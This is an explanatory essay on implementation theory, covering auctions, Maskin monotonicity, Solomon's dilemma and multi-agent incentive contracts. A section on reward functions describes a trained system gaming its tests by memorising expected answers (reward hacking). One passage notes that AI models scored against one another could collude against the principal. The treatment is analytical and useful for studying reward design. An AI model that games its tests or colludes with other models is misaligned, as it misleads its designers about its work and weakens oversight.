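# Full and partial implementation, and reward functions with unintended optima

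## What it means for an incentive scheme to have several solutions

Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies whether a set of rules can lead self-interested people to the outcome their designer wants. A contract, an auction or a voting procedure can have several stable results, and the designer may like only some of them. Implementation is partial when a wanted outcome is among the stable results, and full when the stable results are exactly the wanted outcomes. Engineers who train AI systems face a similar problem. They train a system to increase a numerical score, but the behaviour they intended and behaviour that games the score may both earn the highest score. Economists have worked since the 1970s on ways to rule out unwanted results, so it matters in practice how similar the two problems are.

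### Mechanisms and equilibria

Implementation theory is part of mechanism design, a field the economist Leonid Hurwicz founded with papers in 1960 and 1972. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines which messages or actions participants may choose and what outcome follows from each combination. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids and the outcome is a sale at some price. A social choice rule specifies which outcomes the designer wants in each possible state of the participants' preferences. The designer usually does not know the state. A government might auction a radio licence, for instance, because it does not know which bidder values the licence most.

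Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives a small example. An authority must choose gas, oil, coal or nuclear power as the one energy source that Alice and Bob will share. In state 1, both care mostly about the present. Alice wants convenience and ranks the sources, from best to worst, as gas, oil, coal, nuclear. Bob wants safety and ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In state 2, both care more about the future. Alice's ranking becomes nuclear, gas, coal, oil, and Bob's becomes oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants a source that both rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

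Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob to name the state, supplies the matching fuel if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. In both states, Alice prefers gas and Bob prefers oil, so she always says "state 2" and he always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the wanted fuel half the time.

Under Maskin's better mechanism, the authority in effect asks the same question but changes what it supplies when the answers conflict. If Alice names state 1 and Bob state 2, it supplies coal; if Alice names state 2 and Bob state 1, it supplies nuclear power. In state 1, Bob now does better by telling the truth whatever Alice says, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice then also tells the truth, because a lie would bring her nuclear power, her last choice. In state 2 the roles reverse, so Alice does better by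 telling the truth whatever Bob says, and Bob then tells the truth too. In each state, the pair of truthful answers is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own.

### A bad equilibrium in the second-price auction

That uniqueness is easy to lose, even in mechanisms that economists admire. In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding above or below her value changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between her bid and her value. If she has overbid, she then pays more than the object is worth to her, and if she has underbid, she misses a profitable purchase. Bidding her true value is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that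 it never does worse than any other bid and does better than each of them in some cases. The textbook chapter *Sealed-bid Auctions* proves that, among auctions that award the object to the highest bidder, only the second-price auction makes truthful bidding dominant.

Suppose a collector values a painting at $100 and a dealer values it at $10. If both bid truthfully, the collector wins, pays $10 and gains $90, and the painting goes to the person who values it most. Now suppose the dealer bids $1,000 and the collector bids nothing. The dealer wins and pays $0, so he can't do better with another bid. The collector could win only by bidding more than $1,000, and she would then pay $1,000 for a painting she values at $100. Neither gains by changing their bid alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, even though the painting goes to the person who values it less and the seller receives nothing.

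The example is one of many such equilibria. *Sealed-bid Auctions* shows that a set of bids is an equilibrium of the second-price auction exactly when the winning bid is at least as high as every other bidder's value and the winner's value is at least as high as every other bid. In the example, the winning bid of $1,000 exceeds the loser's value of $100, and the winner's value of $10 exceeds the loser's bid of $0. Neither condition relates the winner's bid to the winner's own value.

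A dominant strategy can coexist with an equilibrium in which nobody uses it because the strategy may be only weakly dominant. The collector loses to a bid of $1,000 whether she bids $0 or her true value of $100, and the dealer wins for free against a bid of $0 whether he bids his true value of $10 or $1,000. Each is indifferent between the truth and the bid actually made, but the two false bids together produce the wrong result. In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) developed this observation into a general test of when a mechanism can make truth-telling dominant and also give the right outcome in every Nash equilibrium. Besides making truth-telling dominant, the mechanism must satisfy what they call the rectangular property. Whenever each participant would do exactly as well by switching, alone, from a false report to the truth, the false reports must lead to the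 same outcome as if everyone were truthful. The auction fails this test because the collector and the dealer are both indifferent in this way, yet the dealer gets the painting under the false bids and the collector gets it under the truthful ones.

Some economists dismiss such equilibria as artificial, with some reason, since a bidder who offers $1,000 for a painting worth $10 to him risks a large loss if anyone else bids seriously. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009) calls an enormous bid met by bids of zero a degenerate equilibrium and excludes it by assuming that nobody bids above their value, which it describes as reasonable in general. This assumption strongly affects the price of anarchy, a standard measure that divides the greatest total value any allocation could create by the value created at the worst equilibrium. In the painting example the price of anarchy is 10, and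 it rises to 10,000 if the dealer's value falls to one cent. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) notes that without a limit on bids it can be infinite even with a single item for sale.

With the limit, the winner's bid lies between the highest rival value and the winner's own value, so the painting always goes to someone who values it most. The seller may still receive nothing. If the collector bids $100 and the dealer bids $0, no one has overbid, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the price is zero. Whether an equilibrium is bad depends on the social choice rule as well as the bids. This one is acceptable to a government that only wants the licence to go to whoever values it most, but not to a seller who wants revenue.

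The designer can also change the rules rather than rely on bidders to behave sensibly. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) studies three or more bidders with independent private values and finds that any effective reserve price, a minimum below which the seller will not sell, leaves a single equilibrium. In *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006) prove a similar result for several identical objects. Without a reserve price, huge bids by some bidders and zero bids by the rest form an equilibrium. With any positive reserve price, bidders whose values exceed it bid truthfully in every equilibrium. A bidder whose value may turn out to be below the reserve will not commit to bidding $1,000 whatever his value, since winning could cost him more than the object is worth, and so his rivals again have a reason to bid. This remedy depends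 on uncertainty about values. If everyone knows that the values are $100 and $10, the dealer can still win with a reserve price of $5, and simply pays $5.

### What the revelation principle promises

Designers usually use the revelation principle to narrow their search among the many possible mechanisms. It concerns direct mechanisms, in which each participant reports their private information, called their type. According to the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome. A designer can therefore find the best result that any mechanism can reach in equilibrium by considering only truthful direct mechanisms.

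The proof can be illustrated with an auction in which the winner pays their own bid and, in equilibrium, everyone bids 90% of their value. A direct mechanism can ask participants for their values and enter a bid of 90% of each reported value. A participant with a value of $100 who reports $50 then gets what a bid of $45 would have brought in the original auction. She does not gain from the false report, because the original strategies were an equilibrium and she would not have gained by bidding $45 there. The same reasoning applies to any mechanism, because lying about one's type only selects a message that was already available and was no improvement.

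The argument carries one equilibrium over to the direct mechanism, but it doesn't establish what else the participants might do in either mechanism. The second-price auction, which is already a direct mechanism, has the truthful equilibrium but also the one with bids of $1,000 and $0. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complained that people often treat the principle as a sufficient condition when it is only a necessary one, and added that the truthful equilibrium is not always the most plausible. Moving to the direct mechanism can even add wrong solutions. Saijo and colleagues recall results from 1979 and 1985 in which some goals needed an indirect mechanism for this reason.

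The double auction shows how much a designer can lose when a scheme has several equilibria. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) analyzes the case where each side's value is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the two trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Some worthwhile trades fail, but an analysis based on the revelation principle shows that no mechanism with voluntary participation can do better on average. The same auction has infinitely many other equilibria, with welfare ranging from that upper bound down to zero.

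### Partial and full implementation

The gap between one good equilibrium and no bad ones is easy to build into Maskin's energy example. Keep the authority's question about the state, but let it cut off both customers if their answers conflict, and suppose that both prefer any energy to none. (This version is not Maskin's.) Telling the truth together is now an equilibrium in each state, since whoever breaks ranks loses their supply. So is lying together. If both say "state 2" in state 1, they get gas, Bob's last choice, and Bob can do nothing about it on his own. The three versions differ only in what follows a disagreement:

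| When the answers conflict | Equilibrium outcome in state 1 (oil wanted) | Equilibrium outcome in state 2 (gas wanted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between oil and gas | Coin toss | Coin toss | No implementation |
| No energy for either | Oil or gas | Gas or oil | Partial only |
| Coal or nuclear power, depending on who said what | Oil | Gas | Full |

(The table leaves out strategies that involve choosing an answer at random.)

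Let E(θ) be the set of equilibrium outcomes of a mechanism in state θ, and F(θ) the set of outcomes wanted in that state. Partial implementation means that in every state at least one member of E(θ) belongs to F(θ). Full implementation means that E(θ) = F(θ) in every state, so every equilibrium outcome is wanted and every wanted outcome is an equilibrium outcome. Maskin found that a social choice rule can be fully implemented only if it has a property now called Maskin monotonicity, which requires an outcome wanted in one state to stay wanted in any other state where it has not fallen in anyone's ranking.

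A third condition, between these two, requires E(θ) to be non-empty and contained in F(θ). Every equilibrium outcome must be one the designer wants, but some outcomes the designer wants may not occur in any equilibrium. If the energy authority would accept either oil or coal, a mechanism whose only equilibrium yields oil meets this condition but not full implementation. When the designer wants exactly one outcome in each state, the condition is equivalent to full implementation. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls the intermediate condition weak implementation, as does the Swedish Academy, whereas Hammond uses "full implementation" for the requirement that every equilibrium be acceptable.

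Novikov's survey compares Western mechanism design with a Russian tradition, the theory of active systems, which grades a mechanism by the designer's result at either the best or the worst solution of the participants' game. If that result is the painting's value to its new owner, the second-price auction above scores 100 at the best solution and 10 at the worst. The Russian school uses the best solution by default. This relies on what the school calls the benevolence hypothesis, that participants choose the action the designer prefers among those that are equally good for themselves. Partial implementation relies on the same kind of goodwill.

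### Reward functions and ten tests

In AI training, the designer writes a reward function that gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and training pushes that score up. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation. An optimum is a policy that no other policy outscores, and there may be several. A policy is acceptable if the designer would approve of it after fully understanding its behaviour, and an optimum that is not acceptable is an unintended optimum. When only one system is being trained, a Nash equilibrium is a policy that the system cannot improve on, so optima correspond to equilibrium outcomes and acceptable policies to wanted outcomes.

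The natural condition for reward functions is the intermediate one, the all-optima requirement. It requires every optimum to be acceptable, but does not require every acceptable policy to be an optimum. For example, a designer who wants a program to sort lists may accept either a fast program or a slow one. If the designer subtracts a little reward for each second of running time, the slow program is no longer an optimum. Full implementation then fails, but this does no harm.

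When a trained system games its score, the cause may vary. Suppose the policy is the finished sorting program, and its reward is the share of tests it passes, where each test is a list and the expected answer. The policy could be a program that sorts any list, or a table that only stores the answers to the original ten tests.

| Case | Honest program | Memorised table | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
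| One of the ten tests is faulty | 9/10 | 10/10 | Partial implementation |
| All ten tests are sound | 10/10 | 10/10 | Full implementation |
| Ten sound hidden tests added, training stops at the table | 20/20 | 10/20 | Neither; the search fails |

If one test has the wrong expected answer, a program that sorts every list correctly loses a point, while a lookup table of the expected answers reproduces the error and loses none. The intended policy is then not an optimum, so the reward function fails to achieve even partial implementation. Better training makes this worse because a more thorough search finds the table more reliably. The designer has to correct the faulty test. Adding more tests would not help, because a program that returns the wrong expected answer for that one list and sorts all the others correctly would still score one point more than the correct program.

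Once all ten tests are sound, the honest program is an optimum, so partial implementation holds. The table is also an optimum, but an unintended one, so the reward function satisfies neither full implementation nor the all-optima requirement. Which program training produces then depends on factors other than the reward, such as where training starts and which program is easier to reach. A designer who trusts training to produce the honest program is relying on something like the benevolence hypothesis. In the incentive problems that Novikov surveys, arbitrarily small bonuses are enough to turn a good result at the best solution into a good result at every solution. A small bonus could break this tie too, but the two programs give identical answers on the ten tests, so the bonus would have to depend on other evidence, such as the program's length or its answers to new lists.

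The hidden tests supply such evidence. The honest program now passes all twenty, while the table passes only the ten it has stored. The margin, which is the gap in reward between the optimum and the best unacceptable policy, rises from zero to half the full score. Training may still stop at the table. If it proceeds by small changes, a half-finished sorting routine may pass fewer tests than the table, and every small step away from the table then lowers the score. The table is a local peak but not an optimum, because another policy scores higher. The reward function fully implements the designer's aim, so the remedy is to change the search by using a different starting point, larger steps or longer training. Mechanisms can fail in a similar way when participants reach no equilibrium. Saijo and colleagues point out that people may fail to coordinate on any equilibrium when a player's best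 choice depends on what others do and others are hard to predict.

In all three cases the designer gets a table of memorised answers. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, usually means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The term fits the first two cases, where the table scores 10/10, but fits poorly when the table scores 10/20 and a better program was available.

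The twenty tests meet the all-optima requirement only if there are just two candidate programs. A longer table with all twenty answers would also score 20/20, and the tie would return. Hiding the tests makes that table hard to find in training, as long as the answers do not leak, but the table is still a possible policy with the highest score. Whether a reward function meets the requirement therefore depends on which policies the designer counts as possible.

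## Two workers whose contract also rewards shirking together

In the painting auction, either bidder could leave the bad equilibrium without losing anything. Employment contracts can have bad equilibria that are harder to remove, because any worker who deviates alone ends up worse off. Economists call the employer the principal and the workers agents. The principal chooses the contract that gets the desired work at the lowest cost, and the agents then play a game whose payoffs depend on that contract.

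### An optimal contract with a second equilibrium

In *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, Demski and Sappington (1984) studied a principal who employs two agents with related production conditions. For example, the agents could be two division managers at a company. Each privately learns whether his costs are low or high, and if one has low costs, the other probably does too. The company wants high output from a manager with low costs and low output from a manager with high costs. A low-cost manager is therefore tempted to produce little and claim his costs are high.

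Because the divisions are linked, the company can check one manager against the other: a manager who produces little while his colleague produces a lot is more likely to be lying. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) describes the cheapest contract that makes honesty an equilibrium. Under it, a manager earns the same for high output whatever his colleague produces, but low output earns him more when his colleague's output is also low.

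Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 75% chance that the two managers have the same costs, and that a manager's satisfaction is the benefit of his pay minus the burden of producing. High output gives a low-cost manager a satisfaction of 10. Low output gives him 16 if his colleague also produces little, and 8 if his colleague produces a lot. If his colleague is honest, a low-cost manager who pretends to have high costs gets 16 a quarter of the time and 8 otherwise, for an average of 10. He gains nothing by lying, so it is an equilibrium for both managers to be honest.

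Now suppose the colleague produces little whatever his costs. A low-cost manager gets 16 by also producing little and 10 by producing a lot. A high-cost manager produces little anyway, and he now always receives the higher rate for it. Low output from both managers is therefore a second equilibrium, and both prefer it to honesty. The company then pays the higher rate for low output and never gets high output.

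Demski and Sappington proposed making honesty a dominant strategy for one of the managers. In the example, the company could pay that manager 16 for high output when his colleague produces little and 8 when his colleague produces a lot. If his costs are low, he then does as well by being honest as by lying, whatever his colleague does, and a small addition makes honesty strictly better. His colleague can now count on his honesty and has no reason to lie either. An honest low-cost manager still gets 10 on average, but his pay is now risky. A risk-averse manager needs a higher average wage to make up for the risk, so the company's wage bill rises.

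### A bonus that nobody collects

Removing a bad equilibrium can also cost nothing. Suppose two workers, A and B, each choose whether to work or shirk, and the principal can tell who worked. The table gives their payoffs after subtracting the cost of effort, with A's first.

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 2, 2 | 2.9, 1.9 |
| A shirks | 1.9, 2.9 | 3, 3 |

If B works, A gets 2 by working and 1.9 by shirking. If B shirks, A gets 2.9 by working and 3 by shirking. B faces the same choices, so both working is an equilibrium and so is both shirking. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a worker who deviates alone loses something, here 0.1. If the principal changes every payoff by less than 0.05, each worker's best responses stay the same and both equilibria remain. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each worker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to work. Both workers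 prefer the shirking equilibrium to the working one, because each gets 3 instead of 2.

Raising A's payoff for working alone from 2.9 to 3.5 makes working strictly dominant for A. When B shirks, A gets 3.5 by working and 3 by shirking. When B works, A gets 2 by working and 1.9 by shirking. Since A will work, B does better by working too, getting 2 instead of 1.9. Both working is therefore the only equilibrium, even if the workers can choose at random. The principal owes the extra 0.6 only if A works while B shirks, which never happens in equilibrium.

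The promise has to be credible, and the workers must not be able to make a binding deal of their own. If they could, B could offer A 0.6 to shirk with him. A would then get 3.6, more than the 3.5 for working alone, and B would keep 2.4, more than the 2 he gets when both work. Glover quotes the economist Jean Tirole's observation that organisations routinely prohibit such side contracts.

Demski and Sappington's principal can't pay a bonus for honesty directly, because she doesn't know the managers' costs. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, found a way to get the same effect. The principal offers one manager a range of extra output levels, and choosing one signals how much he thinks the other manager is cheating. The payments make honesty the only equilibrium. Nobody chooses the extra levels in that equilibrium, so offering them costs the principal nothing.

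Glover gives a similar scheme in which manager A can produce slightly less than the usual low output and in effect bet that B's output is low. Suppose the chance of equal costs is still 75%, and A has high costs and produces 80% of the usual low output. Under Glover's formula, his satisfaction rises by 0.2 if B produces little and falls by 0.75 if B produces a lot. An honest B produces little 75% of the time, so the bet changes A's satisfaction by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about −0.04 on average, and A declines it. If B always produces little, A gains 0.2 for certain and takes the bet, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both managers to always produce the usual low output.

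This scheme removes the bad equilibrium only because A has no best choice when B cheats. A would gain 0.225 by producing 90% of the usual low output and almost 0.25 by producing 99%. He can always do better by moving closer to 100%, but at 100% there is no bet. The economist Matthew Jackson criticised mechanisms of this type in 1992, and Glover finds the criticism compelling for anyone who hopes to explain how real institutions work.

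Glover's own scheme, from 1994, adds a single output level between low and high. A low-cost manager prefers this middle level to low output whatever his colleague does, while a high-cost manager doesn't, so choosing it reveals that a manager's costs are low. Once each manager knows that a low-cost colleague will never produce the low output, a low-cost manager does better with high output than with the middle level. The argument needs only two rounds of ruling out choices that are always worse than another, and the principal's cost can be as close as she likes to that of the original contract. Maskin's monotonicity condition concerns which goals allow a complete remedy in general, but in this problem one extra option is nearly enough.

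### Hidden effort

The free bonus for A depended on the principal knowing who worked. In *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) studied principals who see only results, which depend on both effort and luck. He worked out when a principal should base agents' pay on how their results compare, assuming that the effort the principal wants only has to be a Nash equilibrium. He ended by discussing the problems with that assumption.

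Glover constructs an example of these problems. Two managers can each work, at a cost of 1, or shirk, and each manager's division then succeeds or fails. The cheapest contract that makes joint work an equilibrium pays a manager 10 if his division succeeds while the other fails. The probability that he earns this bonus depends on both managers' effort:

| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
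| Manager works | 10% | 15% |
| Manager shirks | 0% | 10% |

A manager whose colleague works expects to earn 1 by working, which just covers his effort, and nothing by shirking, so his net payoff is zero either way. If his colleague shirks, he expects a net 0.5 by working and 1 by shirking. Joint work is therefore an equilibrium only because each manager is indifferent between working and shirking when the other works. Joint shirking is a strict equilibrium, and both managers prefer it.

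To make a manager work even when his colleague shirks, the bonus b must satisfy 0.15b − 1 > 0.1b, so it must exceed 20. This time the principal does pay for the change, because when both managers work, each still has a 10% chance of succeeding while the other fails, and his expected pay rises from 1 to 2. The principal can't reserve the larger bonus for a manager who works alone, because the same results can occur when both work.

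The principal can do better by also asking each manager to forecast his own division's result, as Arya and Glover proposed in 1995. Glover's version of their scheme adds a tiny reward for a correct forecast and makes it 20% larger for a correct forecast of failure. A manager who works succeeds at least 65% of the time and so does best to forecast success, while one who shirks succeeds half the time and does best to forecast failure. The principal pays a manager a bonus of just over 20 if his colleague has forecast failure and just over 10 otherwise. This gives a manager a reason to work even if his colleague shirks. In equilibrium both work and forecast success, so the principal pays only the smaller bonus and the tiny forecasting rewards.

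### The price of a unique equilibrium

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, lecture slides on a result he published in 2004, Winter (2024) calculates how much more a principal must pay to make effort by both workers the only equilibrium. Two workers each perform one task in a joint project, which succeeds only if both tasks do. Effort costs a worker c and guarantees that his task succeeds; without effort it succeeds half the time. The project's chance of success is therefore 0.25 if neither worker makes an effort, 0.5 if one does and 1 if both do. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and the only incentive she uses is a bonus v, which she pays each worker if it does.

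If one worker works, the other's effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. The other is then willing to work if 0.5v ≥ c, so the bonus v must be at least 2c. Promising each worker 2c, for a total of 4c, therefore makes joint effort an equilibrium. If his colleague shirks, a worker's effort raises the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5. He is then willing to work only if 0.25v ≥ c, which requires a bonus of at least 4c. With a bonus of 2c, he gets 0.5 × 2c − c = 0 by working and 0.25 × 2c = 0.5c by shirking, so joint shirking is a strict equilibrium of the same contract.

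Joint shirking remains an equilibrium as long as both bonuses are below 4c. At least one worker must therefore get 4c, which makes him willing to work whatever his colleague does. The other can then count on his colleague to work, so 2c is enough for him. The minimum total is 4c + 2c = 6c. (At exactly these amounts, the workers are sometimes indifferent between working and shirking, and an extra cent each makes them prefer to work.) The project always succeeds when both work, so the principal does pay the additional 2c. Novikov's arbitrarily small bonuses don't help her, because Novikov assumes the principal observes what each agent does.

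The workers are identical, but one earns twice as much as the other. Equal bonuses would have to be 4c each, for a total of 8c. This unequal pay is the discrimination in Winter's title, and he offers it as an explanation for large pay differences among similar managers in the same firm.

The price rises quickly with the number of workers. Suppose there are n workers, and a task succeeds with probability α if its worker shirks. The bonus that makes a worker indifferent when k others work is

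v(k) = c / [αⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹(1 − α)].

The cheapest contract with a unique equilibrium pays v(0) to one worker, v(1) to another and so on up to v(n − 1). With α = 0.5, three workers get 8c, 4c and 2c, a total of 14c. A total of 6c would be enough to make joint effort an equilibrium, but not the only one. With ten workers, the total is 2,046c for a unique equilibrium and 20c if others are allowed, and few projects would be worth 2,046c.

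Making joint effort the only equilibrium is expensive here because a worker's effort raises the chance of success more when his colleague also works. Suppose instead that the chance of success is 0 with no workers, 0.6 with one and 1 with both. A worker's effort then adds 0.4 if his colleague works and 0.6 if his colleague shirks. A bonus just above 2.5c is enough to make him work in either case, so joint effort is the only equilibrium, at no extra cost. Glover finds the same in a contest between two managers whose results are related only through a stroke of luck that makes both succeed. Working raises a manager's chance of the bonus most when his colleague shirks, so a contract that makes him willing to work beside a working colleague also makes him willing to work alone.

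### Newer contracts with a guarantee

A principal can pay less than in Winter's scheme by not telling agents each other's bonuses. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) consider a principal who tells each agent only his own bonus and the probabilities of different rankings of the agents. The bonus is large enough that an agent will work as long as he expects everyone ranked above him to work. The best scheme of this kind gives identical agents the same bonus, and paying them unequally costs the principal more.

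The saving comes from averaging the effect of a worker's effort over his two possible ranks. Suppose a worker in Winter's two-person project thinks he is equally likely to be ranked first, when he can't rely on his colleague, or second, when he can. His effort adds 0.25 to the chance of success if he is first and 0.5 if he is second, or 0.375 on average, so he needs a bonus of about 2.67c. Two such bonuses total 5.33c, which is less than Winter's 6c but still more than 4c.

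Computer scientists have looked for guarantees in much larger teams, where finding the exact best contract may be impractical. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay each agent a share of the value the team creates. Its main guarantee covers submodular rewards, for which an extra action adds less value when the team is already doing more. Given a contract with a good equilibrium, its method computes a new contract under which every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of what she got in the original good equilibrium, however many agents there are. The guarantee extends to coarse correlated equilibria, a broad class that includes the long-run results of agents who adjust their behaviour as they learn. For XOS rewards, a somewhat wider class, no such guarantee is possible, even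 one limited to Nash equilibria without randomisation. The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) highlights an earlier guarantee for submodular rewards because it doesn't depend on which equilibrium the agents choose.

A principal can also avoid the problem by not letting one agent's pay depend on another's result. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) examines contracts that pay the same amount w for every success, whoever achieves it. An agent whose effort costs c and succeeds with probability q works if wq is at least c. His decision doesn't depend on his colleagues' choices, so each value of w leads to exactly one set of working agents. But the principal gives up the comparisons that made Demski and Sappington's contract cheap, and she can't offer a higher rate to an agent who needs it.

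Sometimes a contract has several equilibria because of what another party expects. In *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025), a worker cares what the job market believes about him, and those beliefs can be self-fulfilling. A low bonus is enough if the employer can assume her preferred equilibrium will occur, but she may need a higher one to rule out the others. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, considers a principal who can contract with only one of two parties, such as a government that subsidises a domestic firm but has no contract with its foreign rival. To guarantee a single outcome, the principal has to pay the firm extra, which Li calls strategic rents. She saves on these rents by setting weaker incentives than she would if she could pick the equilibrium, so in the trade example the domestic firm produces less.

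### Whether the agents would choose the good equilibrium anyway

A principal might reasonably decline to pay for uniqueness if she expects the agents to coordinate on the equilibrium she wants. In Winter's example with bonuses of 2c, each worker gets c when both work and 0.5c when both shirk, so workers who can agree on a joint plan have no reason to choose shirking. Winter shows that when effort becomes more productive as more agents work, paying everyone v(n − 1) is enough if groups of agents can change their strategies together. In the two-worker case, this brings the total bonuses back down to 4c.

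The total bonus can be lower still if the workers act one after the other. Suppose B sees whether A has worked and has a bonus just above 2c. B then works if A worked and shirks if A shirked. A's effort therefore raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 1, so A needs a bonus of only 4c/3. The total is about 3.33c, compared with 4c when both workers moved at once, and even with 4c joint effort was only one of the equilibria.

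Without a joint plan or a fixed order, the workers' shared preference for the good equilibrium may not be enough. If the bonuses are raised slightly to 2.1c, a worker gains 0.05c by working when his colleague works, but loses 0.475c by working when his colleague shirks. Working is therefore worthwhile only if he is more than 90% sure that his colleague will work.

The argument for relying on coordination fails when the agents prefer the bad equilibrium. Demski and Sappington's managers both do better when they always produce little, and in the two-by-two game each worker gets 3 if both shirk and 2 if both work. If such agents can communicate, they would have reason to coordinate against the principal, whether they are managers or AI models that a company scores against one another. The principal therefore needs to know which equilibrium the agents would choose together before she decides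 whether guaranteeing the good equilibrium is worthwhile.

Repeated work gives agents another way to coordinate. *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents* (Chandrasekher, 2015) starts from a contract similar to one Ching-to Ma proposed in 1988, in which agents see one another's effort and report on it. An agent gets a secure wage if his monitor reports that he worked, and he can then earn a bonus by reporting a colleague who shirked. If the agents work together only once, they can't collude in equilibrium. They also can't collude if they work together for a known number of periods, because collusion would fail in the last period, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

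If the relationship has no fixed end, this reasoning has no starting point, and just repeating the contract allows equilibria in which the agents shirk and cover for each other in every period. Chandrasekher considers these at least as plausible as the efficient equilibrium. He adds statistical audits of output over longer and longer stretches of time. If the agents fail an audit, their pay drops permanently to slightly below their outside wage. As the agents become more patient, the principal's payoff in every equilibrium approaches what she would get if she could observe effort herself.

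## Maskin's condition for ruling out every bad equilibrium

Each contract in the previous section needed its own repair, such as a larger bonus, an extra output level or a forecast. In the mid-1970s Maskin found that whether a goal allows any repair depends on how the participants' rankings of the outcomes change from one state to another.

### Why full implementation requires monotonicity

A mechanism can respond to the state only through what the participants do. Suppose outcome a results from an equilibrium in one state, and in a second state a has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any other outcome. Then nobody has a new reason to change strategy, so a is an equilibrium outcome in the second state too. If the designer wants a in the first state but not in the second, no mechanism can fully implement that goal.

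To state this formally, let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that participant i ranks no higher than a in state θ. A social choice rule F is Maskin monotonic if, for every outcome a and every pair of states θ and θ′,

a ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i together imply a ∈ F(θ′).

Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, prove in a few lines that full implementation requires this:

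1. Suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and a ∈ F(θ). Some combination of messages m is then a Nash equilibrium in θ and leads to a.
2. Let Oᵢ be the set of outcomes that participant i can reach by changing only his own message. Since m is an equilibrium in θ, he prefers none of them to a, so Oᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ).
3. If Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for everyone, then Oᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for everyone. Nobody gains by deviating from m in θ′ either, so m is an equilibrium there.
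4. Every equilibrium outcome in θ′ belongs to F(θ′), so a ∈ F(θ′).

Partial implementation doesn't require monotonicity, because step 4 fails: a may be one of the unwanted equilibrium outcomes that partial implementation tolerates.

The energy authority's rule from the first section is monotonic. When the state changes from 1 to 2, oil falls below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking, so monotonicity allows the rule to drop oil. It also allows the rule to drop gas when the state changes from 2 to 1, because gas falls in Bob's ranking.

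Many voting rules are not monotonic. Suppose three of seven voters rank candidate a first, two rank b first, and two rank the candidates c, b, a. Under plurality rule, a wins with three votes. If the last two voters change their ranking to b, c, a, then b wins with four votes, although a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the Borda count, which awards points by rank, also fails when there are at least three candidates. If voters may have any strict ranking, and a rule always picks a single winner from three or more possible ones, it is fully implementable only if one voter always gets her favourite. A designer who accepts several outcomes in a state can choose from more monotonic rules. For example, the rule that accepts an outcome unless there is another that everyone strictly prefers is always monotonic.

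### The judgment of Solomon

In the First Book of Kings, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (2022) retells the story. King Solomon orders his men to cut the baby in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival, and the other tells him to go ahead. He gives the baby to the woman who tried to save it. His trick depended on the impostor not understanding it. If she had known that he would give the baby to a woman who protested, she could have protested too.

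Suppose instead that Solomon has to announce his rules in advance. He can give the child to Anna (outcome a), give it to Beth (b) or have it cut in two (c). Both women know who the mother is.

| State | Anna's ranking | Beth's ranking | Outcome Solomon wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| α: Anna is the mother | a, b, c | b, c, a | a |
| β: Beth is the mother | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

The mother would rather lose her child than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die than see the mother keep it. Anna is the mother in state α, and Beth is the mother in state β. Between α and β, outcome a (Anna gets the child) stays at the top of Anna's ranking and rises from last to second in Beth's. Monotonicity therefore requires Solomon to want a in β as well, but he wants b (Beth gets the child). Because his goal violates monotonicity, no mechanism of this kind can fully implement it.

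Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in α that gives the child to Anna. Beth ranks that outcome last in α, so she would send a different message if doing so changed the outcome. Since she is in equilibrium, no message of hers can change it. The same is true in β, and Anna has no reason to change her message there because she already gets her favourite outcome. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in β, where they give the child to the impostor.

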